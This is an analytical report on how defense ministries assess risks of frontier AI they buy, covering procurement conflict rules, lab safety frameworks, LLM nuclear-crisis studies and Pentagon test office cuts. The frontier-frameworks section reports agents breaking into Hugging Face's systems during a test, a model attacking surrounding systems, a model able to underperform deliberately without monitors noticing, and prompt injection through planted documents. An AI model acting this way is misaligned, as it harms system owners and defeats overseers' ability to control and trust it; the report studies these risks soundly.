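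Speed also matters after release. When models change as often as the Pentagon's Emil Michael said they do, a careful six-month study may describe a product that nobody uses any more. An outside team has to negotiate access, obtain security clearances and learn how the system works. The developer's staff have already done most of this, and they can often correct the faults they find.

Goussac and Boulanin list a shortage of skilled workers among the difficulties armed forces face when they buy AI, along with hype that hides what the products can do. They also describe testing machine-learning systems as expensive. A ministry that refused all help from developers would probably produce fewer assessments, some of them poor.

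These arguments give governments a strong reason to get information from developers, but a much weaker reason to let them judge the risks. The government could ask for the test logs, abandoned runs and early results, and have someone else draw the conclusions. The companies are also partly responsible for the shortage of outside experts, since they hire many of the people who could do the work and restrict what the rest can examine. If a ministry relies on developers because nobody else is qualified, and so never pays for anyone else to become qualified, it will still depend on developers in ten years.

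Developers also tend not to know how the military uses their technology. Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept. A company can't assess how its model behaves in strikes if it can't tell whether the model was involved.

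A seller's warnings about its product deserve more trust than its reassurances. A company that reports that its model invents sources in one summary out of 20 is probably telling the truth, because the admission could hurt sales, but it has a reason to call the model reliable whether or not it is. Warnings about how powerful the next model will be should be treated like reassurances when they also serve as advertisements. How many damaging admissions a customer hears depends partly on how it responds to them. If the Pentagon cancelled a contract every time a company admitted a fault, companies would soon learn to look less hard for faults.

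### A worked example: a sharp-eyed developer and a candid outsider

Invented figures can show how much candour a ministry should demand in exchange for expertise. Suppose that 20% of the AI systems offered to a ministry contain a serious hazard. An outside assessor detects 80% of the hazards and reports every one. The developers, who know their systems better, detect 95% but report only half of what they detect. Both raise a false alarm on 10% of the safe systems. For 1,000 systems, of which 200 are hazardous, the results are:

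| | Outsider | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous systems detected | 160 | 190 |
| Hazardous systems reported | 160 | 95 |
| Hazardous systems declared safe | 40 | 105 |
| Safe systems declared safe | 720 | 720 |
| Share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong | 40 of 760 (5.3%) | 105 of 825 (12.7%) |

Before any assessment, a given system had a 20% chance of being hazardous. A "safe" verdict from the developer lowers that chance to 12.7%, so it provides some information even though the developer is rather dishonest. A "safe" verdict from the outsider lowers it to 5.3%, and one from a fully candid developer would have lowered it to 1.4%.

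The developer reports more hazards to the ministry than the outsider does if it discloses more than 84% of those it detects, since 0.95 × 0.84 is about 0.80, the outsider's detection rate. But the ministry cannot observe what share the developer discloses, because the hazards it withholds leave no record outside the company.

The ministry can estimate what share of the hazards a developer has reported by comparing the developer's list with an outsider's. If the outsider finds 160 hazards and the developer had already reported 76 of them, or 47.5%, then the developer has probably reported about the same share of all the hazards. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The method doesn't show whether the developer missed the other hazards or hid them, but for the ministry's purposes the effect is the same. It requires an outsider to look at some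 of the systems.

The outsider's advantage depends on its access. If the developer gives the outsider only a few weeks with a restricted version of the model, and the outsider's detection rate drops from 80% to 50%, then 12.2% of its "safe" verdicts will be wrong, which is hardly better than the half-silent developer's rate. An independent assessor with limited access may give a ministry more confidence than its work justifies.

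The ministry can also use both assessors. If it accepts a system only when both call it safe, and their mistakes are independent, 21 hazardous systems and 648 safe ones get through. The chance that an accepted system is hazardous falls to 3.1%, which is lower than with the outsider alone, even though the developer hides half of what it knows. But the ministry also rejects 152 safe systems instead of 80. The assumption of independence is generous, because an outsider who relies on the developer's documents will tend to miss what the developer left out. Even so, these figures support asking developers for an assessment and checking it against an outsider's.

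### The US procurement rule on impaired objectivity

American procurement officials have dealt with such conflicts for decades. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, a contractor has an organisational conflict of interest when its other activities or relationships leave it unable to give the government impartial advice, might impair its objectivity in doing the work, or give it an unfair competitive advantage. AcqNotes' *Organizational Conflict of Interest* reproduces the full definition. Lawyers call biased advice or work "impaired objectivity". *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, traces the category to a 1995 GAO decision about Aetna Government Health Plans.

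The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5*, in the version effective from March 2026, requires contracting officers to look for such conflicts early and to avoid, neutralise or mitigate significant ones before awarding a contract. A company may not evaluate its own offers to the government, or a competitor's, without safeguards for objectivity. A company that directs the engineering of a system for the government may not also supply that system unless it has overall responsibility for building it. Directing the engineering includes writing test requirements and evaluating test data.

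That last exception is a large one for AI developers because they build their own systems. A company that has done the most advanced development work will know more than its competitors, and the regulation treats this advantage as unavoidable and fair. In one of the regulation's examples, a company that develops new electronic equipment and then writes the specifications may also supply the equipment, but in another, a company that the government pays to write specifications for a competitive purchase of computer hardware may not compete for that purchase.

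A frontier lab looks like the first company when it tests its own model, and more like the second when it comments on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI, as all four companies agreed to do in 2025. Even in that second case, the rule might not stop the lab from selling, because general comments on strategy are not specifications, and the regulation is more lenient when several contractors helped write the description of the work.

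The words "impaired objectivity" don't appear in subpart 9.5, but regulators have tried to add them to the rulebook. After Congress passed a law on the subject in December 2022, they published a proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), in the Federal Register on 15 January. It would have moved the conflict rules to a new subpart, 3.12, and defined impaired objectivity to include having "an incentive to provide other than impartial advice". That fairly describes a lab that forecasts the dangers of its own next model. But the proposal would also have exempted purchases of commercial products, and let a contracting officer accept the risk of biased advice if the risk was manageable and the expected benefit outweighed it.

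The administration then began to rewrite the whole regulation. The new text for Part 9, which *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025) dates to 21 August 2025, changed little in the conflict rules in subpart 9.5. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* reports that the rewritten Part 3 left out the January proposal and that regulators deferred the subject to a later policy. Formal rulemaking started in June 2026 with 20 parts of the regulation, including Part 3 but not Part 9, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*.

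Subpart 9.5 covers procurement contracts, so it does not automatically bind an other transaction agreement, which is legally distinct. It therefore probably does not apply to the 2025 awards to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Pentagon can still write conflict-of-interest terms into an agreement. The Intercept mentions no such terms in its account of the contracts, though the government blacked out large parts of the documents.

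Applying the regulation might not have changed much. An agency head, or a senior official acting for them, can waive any of the conflict rules in writing by finding that applying the rule in a particular case would not serve the government's interest. But someone would still have had to identify the conflict, describe its extent and sign the waiver, and the 2025 agreements may contain no such record.

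### Why a state cannot hand legal review to a supplier

International law makes states responsible for one kind of assessment. Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Goussac and Boulanin treat these reviews as the main international legal duty relevant to military purchasing.

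The treaty places the duty on each "High Contracting Party", meaning a state that has joined it. A software company cannot join, and a state cannot use a private contract to release itself from its promise to other states. If the company's analysis is wrong, the state is still responsible for the review.

The developer couldn't answer the legal question on its own anyway. Whether a weapon is lawful depends on where and against whom a state plans to use it, and on which other treaties that state has signed. Software that recognises vehicles might be lawful for use against tanks in open desert but unlawful on a crowded road where it often mistakes buses for troop carriers. The developer can report how often the software makes that mistake, but only the armed forces know where they intend to use it.

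The supplier's role is to provide evidence, such as error rates for each kind of target and the conditions in which its engineers tested the system. Goussac and Boulanin point out that a state can secure this evidence through the contract, which determines what the supplier must deliver and prove. If a state signs without asking for the test results, its lawyers may have only marketing material to review.

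The duty has gaps. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own rules. The treaty doesn't define "new", which makes it hard to apply to a model that its developer updates every few weeks. It also doesn't define "weapon, means or method of warfare". That phrase probably covers a program that selects targets, but it may not cover a chatbot that summarises the reports an officer uses to select them, even though a mistake in the summary could also kill people.

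## How developers forecast risk, and which military risks their methods miss

A defense ministry that asks an AI company for evidence about risk gets only what the company's methods can produce. In 2025 the Pentagon credited the labs with "tradecraft", and their safety frameworks are a good public guide to it. In each framework, a company lists dangerous abilities that a future model might have, explains how its staff will look for them, and says what it will do if they find one. Forecasting was part of the idea early on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks.

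### Thresholds, warnings and trends

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all build their frameworks around capability thresholds, which describe things a model could do that would make serious harm much more likely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each danger it tracks. In biology, a model is "High" if it could give someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It is "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat.

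These thresholds concern what a model can do. This makes the forecasters' job easier, because they can measure ability in-house and don't have to predict how people will use the model. But a ministry that wants to know how likely an attack is must also estimate who would attempt one.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "early warning evaluations" to alert the company before a model reaches a dangerous threshold. The alert thresholds are set lower than the real one to leave a safety buffer. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a score of 100, models gain 3 points a month, and the company tests every four months. The alert threshold has to be 88 or lower. If it is set at 88 and progress then doubles to 6 points a month, a model that scored 87 and raised no alert will score 111 by the next test. Google's staff may test more often or lower the alert threshold when progress speeds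 up, but they have to notice the change first.

The pace of progress therefore needs its own forecast. The usual method is to combine many benchmarks into one index, plot each model's score against its date, and extend the line. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the slope of such a trend as one test of its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

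"Double" here means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, which together have the effect of a ninefold increase in computing power. A doubled year would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

Developers can use trend lines to predict how their next model will score on an existing test. Trend lines are of little use for predicting which untested abilities the model will have, and those abilities may matter more to a military.

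When models score at or near the maximum on the available tests, the labs ask people for their judgement instead. In February 2026, Anthropic based a judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates frontier models. One answer in a sample that small changes the result by about six percentage points, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

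Experts also use their judgement to decide cases that tests don't settle. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, describes deciding whether a threshold has been met as a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

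The companies also differ in how firmly they bind themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that pausing alone might let less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

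### One threshold from definition to release

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack shows how these methods work together. A model meets the threshold if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

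OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In early August it tested an unreleased model, Astra, for a few days, and its staff concluded that they could not rule out the Critical level. The company announced this the next day, 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and promised to have government agencies and some safety organisations test the model.

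Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws, but the staff worried that it might have seen the answers in training. For better evidence, they assembled 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

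OpenAI's measuring looks good. When a test result was open to doubt, the staff built a harder test, and they acted on the early finding before they were sure of it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. The company estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work monitored. Some of this was a response to a separate failure, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test.

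The decision to release is harder for an outsider to check. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is not a numerical standard. As part of its evidence, it re-created the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform in a test without the monitors noticing. OpenAI has not suggested that Astra did so here, but this ability makes its clean result weaker evidence.

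It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. It halted much of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. It was up to OpenAI to judge whether those controls amounted to a Critical standard, set the threshold, grade the tests and decide on the release.

The first public warning came 27 days before the release. Unless the Pentagon heard earlier in private, its cyber defenders also had 27 days' notice, much less than the months a developer could in principle give.

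### How the forecasts turned out

Many of the labs' published forecasts are too vague to score. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, but that it was on the cusp of systems that soon would. Ten months later it treated one model as High in cybersecurity, and within 17 months of the forecast it called one Critical. The forecast was right about the direction, but "soon" could also have meant three years.

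OpenAI warned again in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and later cited the transition as one its framework had handled well. Such forecasts can be partly self-fulfilling, because the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. This is prudent, but it means the company also decides whether its own forecast came true.

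Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a more specific prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, saying that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own codebase in May 2026, 14 months after the prediction. Amodei was therefore too early even about his own company, which has strong reasons to use its product heavily. But the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast that it would stay there would have been much less accurate.

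At least some outsiders underestimated how much AI progress would speed up. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had not reached double the old rate, but that it was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. In November, METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covered the estimate in the newsletter thezvi, was surprised that it surprised people. He recalled that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the labs, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

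METR's figure includes causes other than AI, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If AI accounts for half of the extra 0.9, the speed-up from AI alone is about 1.45 times, still above Greenblatt's range. At the bottom of METR's interval, it would be 1.25 times, and Greenblatt's forecast would have been right.

This one case suggests that insiders' advantage comes from access to internal data, though it doesn't establish that insiders are generally better forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. People outside Anthropic could not have known those models' scores, however good their judgement was. METR's staff hadn't trained the models, but they reached their estimate once they had access. That supports giving a developer's data to outsiders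 and letting them draw the conclusions.

METR's interval includes 2, so the measurement alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. A few days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had, basing that conclusion on what it expected from future models.

A company can forecast a risk correctly and still be unprepared for it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model skilled at both hacking and working alone might get around the barriers meant to contain it. The Hugging Face break-in closely matched that warning. None of the models involved was rated Critical, since Astra, the first model to receive that rating, took no part. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitoring at the time did not cover every training and test run in which a model used tools. An official who receives a risk forecast from a developer should probably ask what the developer has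 done about the risk.

### What a commander needs to know

The dangers in these frameworks matter to armed forces, such as a model that helps an enemy make a biological weapon or break into a logistics network, or a sudden acceleration in AI research. But officers who use a model every day also face more ordinary dangers. The model may mark the wrong building as a target or give advice that makes a crisis worse. Staff may stop checking its answers, and the enemy may jam it or feed it false information.

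OpenAI's criteria help explain why its framework leaves such dangers out. The company closely tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "New" means that nobody could have caused the harm in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. A strike on the wrong building will usually fail both tests, because it kills fewer people and armies hit wrong buildings long before language models existed. The criteria are reasonable for deciding when to hold back a product from all its users, but they would be bad for deciding whether a targeting cell should use it.

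The company's legal framework sets the bar lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren would be large enough to count if a model had contributed materially to it. But OpenAI applies the definition to four categories: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Striking the wrong target doesn't obviously fit any of them.

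Companies also choose which risk categories to include, and they can change them. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion from its Preparedness Framework to other policies, while Google's framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields where automated research could threaten international security, but for now it tests only for automated AI research, which it finds easier to assess.

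Anthropic comes closest to addressing the commander's problem. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. The company expects that this threshold may one day apply to systems inside governments. However, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company analyses intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes. A commander who acts on a false report faces much the same consequences whether the model produced it deliberately or by accident.

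Testing the model alone is not enough, because the people who use it may trust its output too readily. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists this tendency, called "automation bias", among the main risks of AI even if the technology develops in a fairly ordinary way. It recommends independent review, audit logs and tests with human users for military decision support. Testers might plant errors in a model's summaries and count how many the analysts catch. The invented figures below show what such a test could reveal.

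| | Summaries with an error | Errors that analysts catch | Summaries with an error that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, wary analysts | 5% | 80% | 1% |
| Older model, trusting analysts | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| Better model, trusting analysts | 2% | 20% | 1.6% |

The better model makes fewer than half as many mistakes, so the developer could truthfully report an improvement. But if the improvement led the analysts to check less carefully, more errors reach the commander than when they distrusted the older model. A developer that never sees the analysts at work cannot measure this increase.

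Developers' tests cover a little of what an enemy might do. OpenAI reports that Astra is much better than its predecessor at resisting prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model will read. An enemy could plant such instructions in documents it expects to be captured. The result doesn't show whether a decoy tank or a false radio message would fool Astra, and it doesn't address lost connections. OpenAI supplies its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, so a jammed link could leave a unit without them after it had come to depend on them.

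Developers can only partly assess the risks of nuclear weapons themselves. OpenAI treats these weapons as an area for research and does not track them as closely as biology, partly because the knowledge needed to build them is secret. It says that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting, which leaves much of the work to the government. This research concerns whether a model could help someone build a bomb. The three companies' lists of tracked dangers do not include the risk that a model's advice might make a government more willing to use one.

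### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Outside researchers have started to test for escalation by having language models act out crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

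On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could signal restraint and attack. Models chose actions from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which were shown to them only as descriptions without numbers. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and told only the side that had the accident.

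No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew. Under pressure, the most any of them did was reduce the level of violence. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance. All-out strategic nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely.

Deadlines greatly changed the results. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. Against all its rivals, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as a model that appeared passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. A tester who had left out deadlines might have certified it as cautious. The samples are small, though, as GPT-5.2's record implies only four games without a deadline and eight with one.

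A second study has far more data and a much simpler task. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, about half of them on escalation. A model read a situation and recommended one action from a short list, rather than playing a game. The five options in the escalation scenarios were no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's place and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, for 380,560 responses.

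Among answers that recommended escalation, the share that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini had the highest rate of recommending no escalation (58% of its answers) and also the highest rate of recommending nuclear use (1.9%). A buyer who looked only at Gemini's average would miss this. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible.

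The models were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, though the researchers changed only the order of the options between runs. A model can usually give the same answer and still produce this result, because if it gives its most common answer 84% of the time, it will give it five times in a row only 42% of the time. But an officer who asks once can't tell whether the answer is the usual one or an exception. Asking several times would help and takes almost no extra effort.

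Neither study shows how a real crisis would go. In Payne's game every match produced a winner, and most ended in a knockout, so the models may have escalated partly because the rules rewarded winning. Jensen and colleagues offered fixed options, which can exclude the answer a model would otherwise have given. In both studies the model's choice was final, whereas in a headquarters the model would more likely draft a summary or a set of options that an officer could reject. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

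The results also have no good standard of comparison. Neither experiment included human players, so nobody can say whether 23% is high for those scenarios. An earlier wargame did include national security experts, and the models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts, but it simulated a conflict between the United States and China with no nuclear options. Real nuclear crises are too rare to provide a base rate.

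Comparisons within each study are more trustworthy than the absolute rates. Even if the scenario is artificial, a buyer should want to know whether two models answer the same question differently, or whether one model changes its answer when someone adds a sentence about survival.

These researchers are not equally independent. Payne works at King's College London. Three of the benchmark's seven authors are from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the other four are from Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon. Scale AI has an interest in whether the military uses such tools, although it did not build any of the eight models.

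Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios, so a developer could run them before every release. Because a developer could also train its models on them, a ministry would still need private scenarios based on its own plans and forces.

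## The Pentagon's test office, a hired evaluator and an Army security review

Officers who depend on a model need somebody to test it with their own people, data and plans, which a developer can rarely do. At the Pentagon, this is mainly the job of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The Pentagon has also hired the company Scale AI to design tests of language models, and an Army official has reviewed the security of a prototype battlefield network. None of these assessors built the systems they assessed, but they differed in their access to information and their incentives.

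### Why Congress created a separate test office

Congress set up the Pentagon's test office in 1983, after a 91 to 5 vote in the Senate. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) traces the decision to scandals over badly tested weapons, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Until then the armed services had largely judged their own tests. A service that has spent years asking Congress for a weapon has much the same interest in seeing it pass as a company that wants to sell one.

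The director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so a general whose programme does badly can't delay the results from reaching them. The law also requires an unclassified version of the office's annual report. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that Congress trusts the office because its reports offer a counterpoint to the services' own accounts of their programmes.

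This is still an assessment by the customer. The director is independent of the services but works for the Secretary, who decides how many staff the office has.

### How an operational test differs from a developer's test

A developer's test normally checks whether a product meets its specification. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains that an operational test checks whether the product will be useful in combat. For a tool that summarises intelligence, a developer might compare 1,000 summaries with the original reports. An operational tester would give the tool to an intelligence section on a night shift, with a poor connection and some planted documents, and see what the commander believed as a result.

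The wider test matters most when the fault lies outside the model. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the evidence so far on the American strike on an Iranian school points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. A developer could have tested its model thoroughly without finding either problem. Testers who ran the whole process, from the stored record to the approved target, would have had a chance of finding them.

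The services do most of the testing, but DOT&E approves the plans and writes its own evaluation afterwards. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records 87 approved test plans in the year to September 2025. The office turned down one plan and one broader test strategy because the programmes lacked the resources to check their simulations against reality.

Its evaluations are often unflattering. These are the shares of systems that fully passed on each question:

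| | Year to September 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective (does the job) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable (usable and maintainable) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The changes in 2025 don't mean much, because the samples are small. If the true pass rate for effectiveness had stayed at 53%, a batch of 11 systems would still produce four or fewer passes about one year in five. The ten-year record is better evidence about the assessor. Of the systems it assessed in that time, the office found barely half to be effective, and it reported this to the people who pay for them. It is hard to think of a seller that has published anything similar about its own products.

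In 10 of its 28 system evaluations that year, the office had too little data from early tests to answer all three questions. This will probably happen more often as the military fields systems sooner.

### The staff cut of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with no more than one senior executive. Officials had seven days to give notice to all other civilian staff and end the contracts that supplied the office with outside personnel. In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems. He estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

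Sources disagree about the size of the office before the cut. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 106 of them were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official's count of 82 civilians. The divisional staff figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. Depending on the starting figure, the order removed between 63% and 76% of the civilian posts. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45.

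The GAO's auditors interviewed the office's action officers, who each follow and assess a set of weapon programmes. They said they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, such as electronic warfare, or both. For about two months they also lost access to much of their test data, because the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit that managed the data, had stopped. They had fewer secure rooms for classified work.

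The office also lost rank, though less obviously. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to two-star generals when they dealt with the services. Mid-level officials took over the deputy roles on top of their existing jobs. Assessors will find it easier to tell a general that his programme isn't working if they have equal standing.

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in one year. The staff cut does not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The list also leaves out most fast-track projects. As of February 2026, it included 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a route that skips many of the usual steps. Action officers feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests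 the law would otherwise require.

Hegseth gave the best argument for the change in a speech in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A unit that waits three years for a fully tested drone must fight with an old one or none in the meantime, and some of its soldiers may die as a result. A test office has little reason to consider the danger of delay. But the Pentagon can only know whether the trade is worthwhile if somebody measures the risk it is taking on, and Hegseth cut the posts of people who did that work.

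Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the order reckless. In August 2026 Warren and other members of the two armed services committees complained that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify it, and asked who had calculated the $300 million. Congress had directed the office to report on the effects of the cut within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but as of May the office had not done so. The members also found that all of the office's unclassified annual reports, which describe how weapons performed, had disappeared from its website by 31 July, though the reports still existed.

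GAO concluded that the cuts limit how widely and how closely the office can oversee testing. Its auditors did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have caught before the cuts. This is limited reassurance, because a smaller test office is also less likely to discover such a weapon. The action officers warned of "undocumented" shortfalls.

### The test office's work on AI in 2026

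Amy Henninger became director on 23 March 2026. She has a doctorate in computer engineering with an emphasis on AI and was the office's first senior adviser on software and cybersecurity, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. At her confirmation hearing she promised to press for "speed and automation everywhere I possibly can", though not at the expense of live testing, Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025) reported. The office has 45 civilians for 173 programmes, so she may have to rely on automation.

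The office completed a study for Congress on testing whether AI systems survive attack. In its annual report, it also calls for well-designed surveys of how tired, overloaded or frustrated operators become, because the military plans to use AI extensively and surveys are often the only way to detect these effects. A developer's benchmark would not measure them. The office says that quantifying the risks of AI systems takes expertise in software integration and data analysis. It plans to study how the recent cuts have affected expertise across the Pentagon's test workforce. One of the two directorates it closed in the reorganisation had covered emerging technologies.

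The annual report has chapters on the F-35 fighter, a truck and a torpedo, but none on Maven or GenAI.mil, the two AI systems that Pentagon staff are most likely to have heard of. The office may be following both anyway.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale it needs. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the Pentagon's timetable supports it. Its January 2026 strategy calls for adopting frontier models within 30 days of release. Checking enough summaries to support a claim at the strictest safety level would take about 5,000 hours, which is a month of full-time work for nearly 30 analysts.

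The military can make useful measurements on a smaller scale. In 2024 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps compared Maven with human analysts and found that Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for the analysts. A commander could act on that result, for example by having an analyst confirm each object before anyone treats it as a target. Kane and Chaudhry could find no more recent public figure. Since then the military has used Maven, with Claude running on it, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The software may have improved a great deal since 2024, but nobody outside the programme can say by how much.

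### Scale AI as test designer and supplier

A ministry that lacks its own experts can hire some. In February 2024 CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, chose Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares data for AI models, to create a framework for testing language models that might support military planning. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* (2024) first reported the choice, and C4ISRNET's *Scale AI to evaluate large language models for Pentagon* (2024) added that the company would produce benchmarks. Scale AI said in its announcement that the measures would help identify models that were ready for military use and could give accurate, relevant answers in the department's own terminology.

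The choice made sense because a benchmark is largely a set of carefully prepared questions and answers, and preparing data was Scale's business. The company also looked fairly neutral, since it was not one of the main developers whose models the Pentagon would be comparing.

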